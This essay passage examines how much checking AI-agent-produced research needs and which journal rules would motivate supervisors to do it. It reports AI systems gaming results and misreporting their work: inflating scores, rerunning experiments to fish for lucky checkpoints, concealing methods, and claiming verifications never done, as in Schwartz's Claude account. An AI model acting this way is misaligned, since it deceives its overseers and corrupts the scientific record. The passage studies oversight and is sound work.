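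The AI results are also out of date, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that newer agents can do the reproductions that most of the AI-led teams failed to do. This makes reproduction a much easier check, but the faulty studies had already passed that kind of check. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight does make AI-assisted social science reliable. However, it tested separate parts of its approach with only 20 runs per condition, and it treats the patterns it found in how those parts combine as exploratory.

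### What the finished paper leaves out

Some flaws in research don't appear in the paper, so even careful reading won't reveal them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such flaws in two systems that automate machine learning research: Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 (Sakana AI's older system).

The researchers gave Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 an invented task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have seen the answer in training. In one test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so no valid method was likely to score much above 80% or 70% on the affected test data. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data provided or had generated its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did much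 the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

Somebody who knew about the flipped labels would have found a score of 100% absurd. But with real data, people rarely know the highest achievable score, and a very high score looks like success to most readers.

Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which results to report. Machine learning researchers set aside some data for a final test of a method. If they try several methods and report the one with the best test score, that score will be too high, because some of it is luck. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects at a time, ranked by their performance before the final test. When the test results agreed with this ranking, the AI Scientist v2 chose the top candidate 82% of the time and never chose the bottom one. When the researchers reversed the test results, so that the weakest candidates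 appeared to do best, it chose the bottom candidate 49% of the time. A paper about that candidate would describe its experiment and impressive score but omit the other four candidates.

The researchers then measured how much easier such flaws are to find with the full record. For each of four kinds of flaw, they collected 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and had a language model judge each one. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and logs.

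This is a large improvement, but a supervisor would still have a lot to check. Given the code and logs, the model flagged about 78% of flawed projects and 30% of sound ones. If 20 of 100 papers had one of these flaws, it would flag roughly 16 flawed papers and 24 sound ones. The supervisor would have to examine those 40 papers by hand and would still miss four flawed ones. If the model had only the paper, its flags would be nearly worthless, because a flagged paper would be about 21% likely to have a flaw, compared with 20% for a paper chosen at random.

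The judge was a small 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves. A specialist with the same files might therefore do much better, or might find natural flaws harder to see. The advantage of having the files seems more likely to hold. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that people can't rely on an automated reviewer by itself, and that reviewing a project's files along with its paper reveals three kinds of failure.

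Newer models still leave important facts out of their papers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two 2026 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better way of training language models. Neither came close to a method that humans had recently published. Both repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their logs show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's log described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

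Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. Its write-up didn't mention this, but the log showed that it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would need to check all of an AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of having the AI do it.

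All of this evidence was available in the logs, but the reruns were part of thousands of hours of computing. To find them, a supervisor would first have had to suspect a problem or have software that could point to the right place. A supervisor who read the whole manuscript and sincerely believed this was a thorough check would have found almost none of the evidence.

### A physicist's two weeks with Claude

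In *Vibe physics*, published on Anthropic's website, Harvard physics professor Matthew Schwartz describes in detail what it takes to supervise a model properly. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation without editing any files himself. The aim was to predict the shape of the debris from colliding electrons and positrons at a point where the standard approximations fail. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, of the kind he would give to a second-year graduate student.

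Schwartz had three AI models help plan the work, which they divided into 102 tasks. Claude then went through the tasks one by one and wrote a summary of each. Schwartz noticed when it skipped half of the first stage and said it was ready for the second. After three days, Schwartz had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. It looked professional, and the plots matched what he expected.

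Then he read the draft properly and found that some formulas didn't match Claude's own notes. When he questioned a suspicious term, he learned that Claude had been covering up the problem. It had also been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of finding out why they didn't. Claude corrected most of these mistakes once he pointed them out, and after a couple more days it could find no more errors when he asked.

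But one plot looked suspiciously good. Schwartz had asked for a band showing the prediction's uncertainty from three sources. Claude had decided that one source made the band too wide and left it out, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. Schwartz then realized that he would have to check every step himself.

The most serious error was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't notice the problem immediately and took hours to confirm it. After he pointed out the wrong part and told Claude to derive it from scratch, Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations that depended on it.

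Asking Claude to verify its work was often useless. It reported verifying things it hadn't checked, and once produced supposed verifications containing numbers that weren't in the paper. Schwartz had more success with standard tests that any correct answer must pass. He had to tell Claude which tests to run, but it could do each in about five minutes, and each one revealed mistakes in the equations or the code.

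He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They caught some errors, and agreement among all three models was a good sign. But in a few cases he found that all three had missed the same terms, and a supervisor who treated their agreement as proof would have published those mistakes.

Getting the results right took about a week, or roughly half of the project. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, so he still saved a lot of time. But a week is much longer than the 20-hour check in the earlier example, and the checking worked because he knew the subject deeply, had chosen a problem he could solve, and watched the calculation develop from the first task. Someone who received only the finished draft would have had to find the faulty formula without any of the earlier warnings.

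Schwartz took full responsibility for the paper in its acknowledgements. He compares Claude to a graduate student, and writes that when such a paper is wrong, everyone knows it is the senior scientist's fault. Readers who regard a supervisor as an inspector would judge him the same way. But his case doesn't show how much the prospect of blame makes an ordinary supervisor check, because he had set out to discover what Claude could and couldn't do, and finding its mistakes was part of the project. His account also leaves out any errors he missed, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

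By the time he wrote it, he was running four or five projects at once and moving between them to check the output. He had chosen to work on harder problems instead of publishing a paper every two weeks. A scientist who chose to publish that often would have to give up much of that week of checking.

### Proofs, calculations and data

How much a supervisor has to check depends heavily on the field. A mathematical proof that software has checked in Lean needs the least, because a human only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the paper says they mean.

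A proof that Lean accepts can still fail to prove the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If someone writing it in Lean accidentally defined "prime" to mean "odd", the statement would become trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof. The software would have worked correctly, but the conjecture would remain open. A mathematician could find this mistake by reading a few lines of definitions, however long the proof was. In more advanced work the definitions can run to many pages, but a supervisor still knows which pages to read.

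A calculation in theoretical physics usually has no such guarantee, but it may have good independent tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a project in which physicists worked out formulas by hand for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then produced a proof in about 12 hours. The formula also satisfied two established relations that a correct answer has to obey. A supervisor can first test such a formula on the small cases and reject it if any answer is wrong. Schwartz had similar tests available, but his calculation had many more parts where an error could go unnoticed.

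Research with data is the hardest to check, because the analysis can be logically and arithmetically correct and still give the wrong answer about the world. Researchers must decide how to handle missing values, whom to leave out of the sample and how to transform the variables. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) identifies such choices, when unstated, as a cause of failures to reproduce published results. Ten such decisions with two reasonable options each allow 1,024 different analyses, and the paper may describe only one.

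An agent can run a great many of them overnight. Suppose that a drug has no effect, and that each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. If the agent tries 20 independent analyses, the chance that at least one of them finds an effect is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. The supervisor could rerun the successful analysis, get exactly the same numbers and find nothing wrong, because the only sign of trouble would be the other 19 analyses in the log.

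People who run agents would also have to judge whether an experiment measured what it was meant to. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on Epoch AI's own work in October 2026. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

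A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newest and strongest, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a reason to be wary of letting a model judge research that it or a similar model produced.

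Astra's 22% figure was accurate, so rerunning the experiment would have reproduced it, and an audit comparing the text with the data would have found no discrepancy. To catch the mistake, a supervisor had to ask why so many runs had ended without an answer and then check the settings.

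## Rules that would make exposure depend on checking

Journals already require authors to declare who had the data or how they used AI. Authors can meet most of these requirements without checking much, so the declarations give supervisors of AI agents little new reason to look for errors. Random audits could give them more reason, but how much depends largely on what the auditors look for. In the earlier example, the 20-hour check would save its author about 3 hours if the journal audited 5% of its papers for errors, and about 20 hours if it audited the same share for evidence that somebody had checked. No journal appears to have tried auditing for evidence of checking.

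Each rule mainly changes one or two factors in the checking condition, $c < e \times d \times r \times L$, such as the cost of the check, $c$, or the loss if a flaw becomes public, $L$.

| Rule | What it mainly changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More than one author must access and verify the data | Chance of finding a flaw | Adopted by The Lancet in 2020 |
| One author acts as guarantor | Loss, for that author | Used by some medical journals |
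| Authors sign a statement of what they checked | Loss, if the statement is false | Partial versions in use |
| Researchers record decisions as they work | Cost of checking | Templates and prototypes |
| Authors publish code and agent logs | Cost of checking, chance of exposure | Voluntary; code is more common than logs |
| Journals audit papers at random | Chance of exposure | Proposed |
| Journals go easy on self-reported errors | Loss | Some practice, no general rule |

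### The Surgisphere papers

In June 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each retracted a paper about COVID-19 patients. Both papers relied on hospital records that Surgisphere, a small American company, said it had collected. Its owner, Sapan Desai, was a coauthor. According to *The Hospitalist*, the academic coauthors apparently had no access to the data. The magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP* reports that Surgisphere refused requests for access, claiming the data were confidential. In *The Lancet*'s retraction notice, which *The Scientist* quotes, three coauthors said they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

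If the coauthors had asked for the data before submission, which would have taken one email, they would probably have met the same refusal. One of them signed even though he directed the heart centre at a leading Boston hospital and so had plenty to lose.

The Lancet then required the declaration that authors sign to state that more than one of them had "directly accessed and verified the data". If academics had worked with a company, one of those authors had to be an academic. The authors also had to tell the editors who had verified the data. Under this rule, the Surgisphere coauthors would have had to obtain the data, make a false declaration or give up the paper.

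In The Scientist's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal*, Mario Malički, who coedits a journal on research integrity, welcomed The Lancet's changes. But he asked how its editors and reviewers, including a statistical reviewer, had missed what other researchers saw as soon as the paper came out, and a rule for authors doesn't address that failure.

The January 2026 version of ICMJE's recommendations is weaker because its provisions on data access do not require anyone to verify anything. It says all authors should be able to review the data. It also says that when academics work with an outside organization, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors did so.

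No study appears to have measured how often the authors named on The Lancet's form verify the data. In the psychology survey, coauthors who had the data often didn't check the results, so the authors named on the form may not always check either.

The supervisor of an agent-produced paper can usually open every file, so accessing the data takes little effort. Verifying it takes more, but a supervisor might think that rerunning the agent's code is enough. The requirement for two people would have more effect, because a scientist working alone with an agent would have to find a colleague willing to verify the data.

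### Guarantors and signed statements

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel proposed that medical journals replace the list of authors with a list of contributors and what each had done. At least one contributor would be a guarantor, who would make an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project and answer for all of it. Some medical journals now ask for a guarantor but still list authors.

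A guarantor can solve the free-rider problem because they can't expect another coauthor to do the checking. But if the check is worth only 1.2 hours of their time, the guarantor will skip it too. A scientist who supervises an agent alone is already the guarantor in practice, so formally naming them as one would change very little.

A guarantor promises to answer for a paper but doesn't say what they checked. A verification statement would show readers where to be careful. For example, a supervisor might write that they had rerun the analysis from the raw data and looked up every reference, but had not tested the code that removed duplicate records.

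Some existing forms come close to this. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* tells authors to name the AI tool they used, its purpose and "the extent of their oversight" in a statement in the published article. The University of Göttingen's *AI tools for research* offers a template for authors to describe how they checked an AI system's output and whether they accepted, modified or rejected it.

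A detailed disclosure of AI use can still omit whether anyone checked the output. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should urgently require detailed accounts of AI use. The essay begins with a disclosure that Kretschmer used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, to recall words and to help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text without it. Readers can see where an AI error might be, but they can't tell whether Kretschmer looked up the precedents.

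Authors who skip a check have more to lose if they specifically stated that they did it. Missing an error is usually an honest mistake, but falsely claiming to have rerun an analysis is misconduct, and eminent scientists lost more than twice as many citations after misconduct as after a mistake. A vague statement such as "The authors reviewed the output" doesn't increase the loss, because it is true even of someone who skimmed the output and so can't be proved false. Even a specific false statement can be exposed only if somebody can compare it with a record of the work.

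### Records kept during the work

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. AI systems now help decide what to study. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of such choices while they work, so that others can check them.

Researchers probably couldn't write such a record afterwards. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* points out that they often use AI informally at many stages of a project and may not be able to reconstruct what they did.

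*TRACE* (Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite, 2026) presents working software for keeping such records. The software logs what a researcher asked an agent to do, what the agent chose, what somebody checked and who accepted the result. Work that nobody has accepted stays marked as such. If an error turns up later, the team can find every result it affected and see whether all of them have been corrected. This should make checking less work, because a supervisor can start with the decisions instead of reading thousands of lines of output.

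Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite plan a pilot study of teams with and without their prototype, and they don't claim that it improves research. They also allow an agent or an automatic process to accept work as long as a researcher remains accountable, so a team could keep complete records showing that no human had looked at any of the work.

A different tool, also called TRACE, has been in use on five research projects at the University of California, Berkeley. According to UC OSPO Network, humans corrected or overrode the AI a little over 12% of the time. The AI may have been right the rest of the time, or people may have approved its work unread. But such records could expose the worst rubber-stamping. Suppose 10% of an agent's decisions are wrong and a careful supervisor notices 60% of those. This supervisor would have only about a 0.2% chance of accepting 100 decisions in a row, so such a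 run would deserve a closer look.

*AI-Use Documentation Template* (Mendoza, 2026) asks students to record what they asked, rejected and checked, and to write down the result they expect before they run an analysis. Committing to an expected result may help them notice an implausibly good score.

All this writing takes time, and AI can do it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes detailed records for AI-assisted work in ethics and concludes that nobody could assemble them afterward. AI models wrote that paper's account from the raw session records, under the author's direction. This is practical, and the raw records keep the account from making the work look tidier than it was. But a supervisor who has an AI write both the paper and the account of supervising it may not have read either.

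### Publishing code and logs

Software can also record the work as it happens. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) distinguishes tools that rely on authors' own reports from tools that log AI use automatically. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* favours logging built into research tools, so that every prompt, output and decision leaves a record without adding to researchers' paperwork. An automatic log is also harder to embellish afterwards.

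*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research-agent systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. (A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices.) The paper proposes a checklist for reviewers that links each disclosure to the kind of failure it could reveal.

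Suppose that good logs halve the time a check takes, from 20 hours to 10. The check still saves only 1.2 hours, so it costs about eight times what it saves instead of 17. If the logs also help the supervisor find 80% of serious flaws instead of 60%, it saves

$$0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.02 \times 500 = 1.6 \text{ hours}$$

which is still far below 10. Better tools for the supervisor are therefore not enough.

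Publishing the logs also lets critics use them. The 10-hour check would then be worthwhile if 12.5% of the remaining flaws became public, compared with 33% for the original check. But probably too few critics would read the logs of an ordinary paper. Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite also note that research records may contain personal information, unpublished ideas or restricted data, so some teams couldn't publish their logs, though they could still show them to an auditor.

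### Random audits for errors

People usually investigate a paper because something in it looks wrong. *Data-NoMAD* (2025) describes a 2014 paper whose data included opinion scores almost identical to those in an earlier survey. Critics found the match, and the scores in later rounds had almost certainly been made up by adding random noise to the first-round scores. An agent's coding error may leave no such sign. Random audits would also cover papers that nobody has reason to suspect.

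Suppose that a journal audits 5% of its papers after publication and each audit finds 60% of serious flaws. The chance that a flaw becomes public rises from 2% to about 5%, and the 20-hour check saves

$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.05 \times 500 = 3 \text{ hours}$$

The check would be worthwhile only if the journal audited more than half of its papers or the loss from a public flaw rose to about 3,300 hours. Audits and logs work better together. If logs cut the time for a check to 10 hours and let supervisors and auditors each find 80% of serious flaws, auditing about 13% of papers would be enough.

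If each audit took 20 hours, auditing even 5% of the papers that arXiv received in October 2026 would take about 42,000 hours, or a month's work for about 270 people.

Software can do part of the checking cheaply. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites research by Russinovich and others on papers from two leading computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. About one paper in 20 had at least two references that were probably invented, and automated checks found them for a few cents per paper. At that price a conference could check every submission, so authors would have to expect invented references to be caught unless they ran the same software first.

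Automated audits of findings are much less reliable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes an AI system that rebuilt the samples of a little over 300 published finance studies and re-estimated their main results. For 271 papers, the new estimate did not closely match the published one. An auditing agent found that the system had made more than minor errors in 24 of these cases, and 14 of those 24 matched after it fixed the errors.

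Some mismatches may come from mistakes in the published papers, but others may come from the AI system or from incomplete descriptions of the original samples. For 115 papers, known gaps remained between the rebuilt sample and the documented rules. A journal that treated every mismatch as an error would accuse many innocent authors, so a person would have to investigate each mismatch. The authors' code and logs would make this easier.

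### Auditing the check instead of the paper

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose audits of what people understand about their work. They designed the audits for AI companies, where agents now write most of the code. No company appears to have adopted them.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, sometimes at random, and study it before telling the people responsible. They would then interview those people for perhaps 90 minutes, as in a thesis defence. The researchers would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. The researchers would get too little notice to cram, and the auditors would weigh evidence of what they understood when they approved the work. If nobody could explain an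 important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to discover a problem. If a share $f$ of the work would fail, the chance that at least one of $n$ audits finds a failure is $1-(1-f)^n$. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if 25% of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. A journal that audited 5% of papers would examine about three a year from a supervisor who published 60. If the supervisor didn't understand a quarter of those papers, the audits would have a better than even chance of exposing it.

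Applied to scientific papers, this approach changes the checking condition. A supervisor who skipped the check risks failing an audit whether or not the paper has a flaw. If $a$ is the share of papers audited, and $s$ is how much more likely a supervisor is to fail after skipping the check than after doing it, the check is worth doing if

$$c < a \times s \times L$$

Suppose that 90% of supervisors who skipped the check would fail, along with 10% of those who did it, and that failing costs as much as a public flaw did in the earlier example. With audits of 5% of papers, the check saves

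$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 500 = 20 \text{ hours}$$

which covers its cost. This is almost seven times what the same number of audits for errors achieved. It also stays the same as agents improve, whereas the reward for finding errors shrinks as errors become rarer.

The weak point is $s$, because a supervisor who studies an agent's explanation for two hours might answer as well as one who spent 20 hours testing the code. If so, $s$ falls towards zero and supervisors will learn the explanation instead of testing the code. Auditors could make this harder by asking what the supervisor tried that might have shown the result to be wrong, and by looking for those tests in the logs. Even supervisors who check honestly will miss many errors, as the teams who spent seven hours on published studies did.

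Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, though the evidence from the flight simulator experiments is mixed. They don't want a failed audit to lead to discipline or a worse performance review. That should make people more candid, but it also reduces what they lose by failing. If failing meant only 40 hours of extra work for a scientist, the check would save 1.6 hours. A company could lose far more from a paused release, so its managers would have a reason to insist on checking. A scientist with 60 other papers would have little to worry about if a journal merely delayed one.

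### Leniency for people who report errors

In the earlier example, a coauthor who found a flaw after publication could expect to lose 10 hours by keeping quiet and 500 by reporting it. A journal can change that choice by treating self-reported errors more gently. Lu and colleagues found that scientists already seem to do this when they decide whom to cite, but an author with a serious error can't be sure of gentler treatment.

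Some medical journals, including The Lancet, have retracted papers with honest errors and published corrected versions in their place. This lets authors keep a publication, though editors decide case by case. A rule announced in advance would be more useful to someone still deciding whether to report an error.

The rule would have to reduce the expected loss from reporting an error to less than 10 hours, which is very little. If 5% of papers were audited for errors, the expected loss from staying silent would rise to 25 hours, so coauthors might accept a moderately unpleasant correction. The rule should also cover coauthors who report somebody else's fraud, since they currently risk being blamed for their association with it.

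If authors can correct a paper later without penalty, they have less reason to check it before publication, and a supervisor could publish everything and let readers find the mistakes. A journal could avoid some of this by reserving leniency for authors who filed a specific verification statement with the original paper. They would have to show that they had tried to find the flaw.

### Who signs and who gives up the tools

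Any rule that depends on a signature can push the risk onto junior researchers. A laboratory head who needs two names for The Lancet's declaration could choose two junior authors, and a doctoral student who hasn't verified the data may feel unable to refuse. The rule would then shift more of the loss to the people who already lose most when a joint paper is retracted.

Bodkin and colleagues deal with this by making whoever directed the work and accepted the results accountable for all of it. The organization chooses whom to send to the interview, but the auditors can also interview others who played a material part. Journals could similarly require a statement from the person with the power to stop the submission. That person should also have to describe their own checks, or a professor will sign the statement and leave all the checking to a student.

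Another worry is that honest scientists will give up useful tools while dishonest ones hide their use. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* discusses a similar objection, that mandatory disclosure burdens honest authors while others misrepresent what they did. For agent-produced papers, the burden is unlikely to deter many people. If an agent cuts the work on a paper from 500 hours to 10, a 20-hour check and 10 hours of record-keeping bring the total to only 40. Ten hours of record-keeping would make no sense for someone who saved an afternoon by having a model write a plotting script, and the Göttingen template sensibly doesn't require researchers to archive every spelling suggestion. Journals could also audit papers whether or not the authors declared AI use, so that nobody could escape an audit by hiding it.

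Fear of failing an audit unfairly is a more serious deterrent. In the example above, a careful supervisor has a 10% chance of failing each audit, and with 24 papers a year the chance of at least one failure is about 11%. An appeal, which Bodkin and colleagues propose, would help. A journal could also penalize only a second failure within a year. This rule would penalize about 29% of supervisors who skipped every check and only 0.6% of those who did them all. But because a single failure would carry no penalty, the penalty for the second would have to be about 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to make 24 checks worthwhile.
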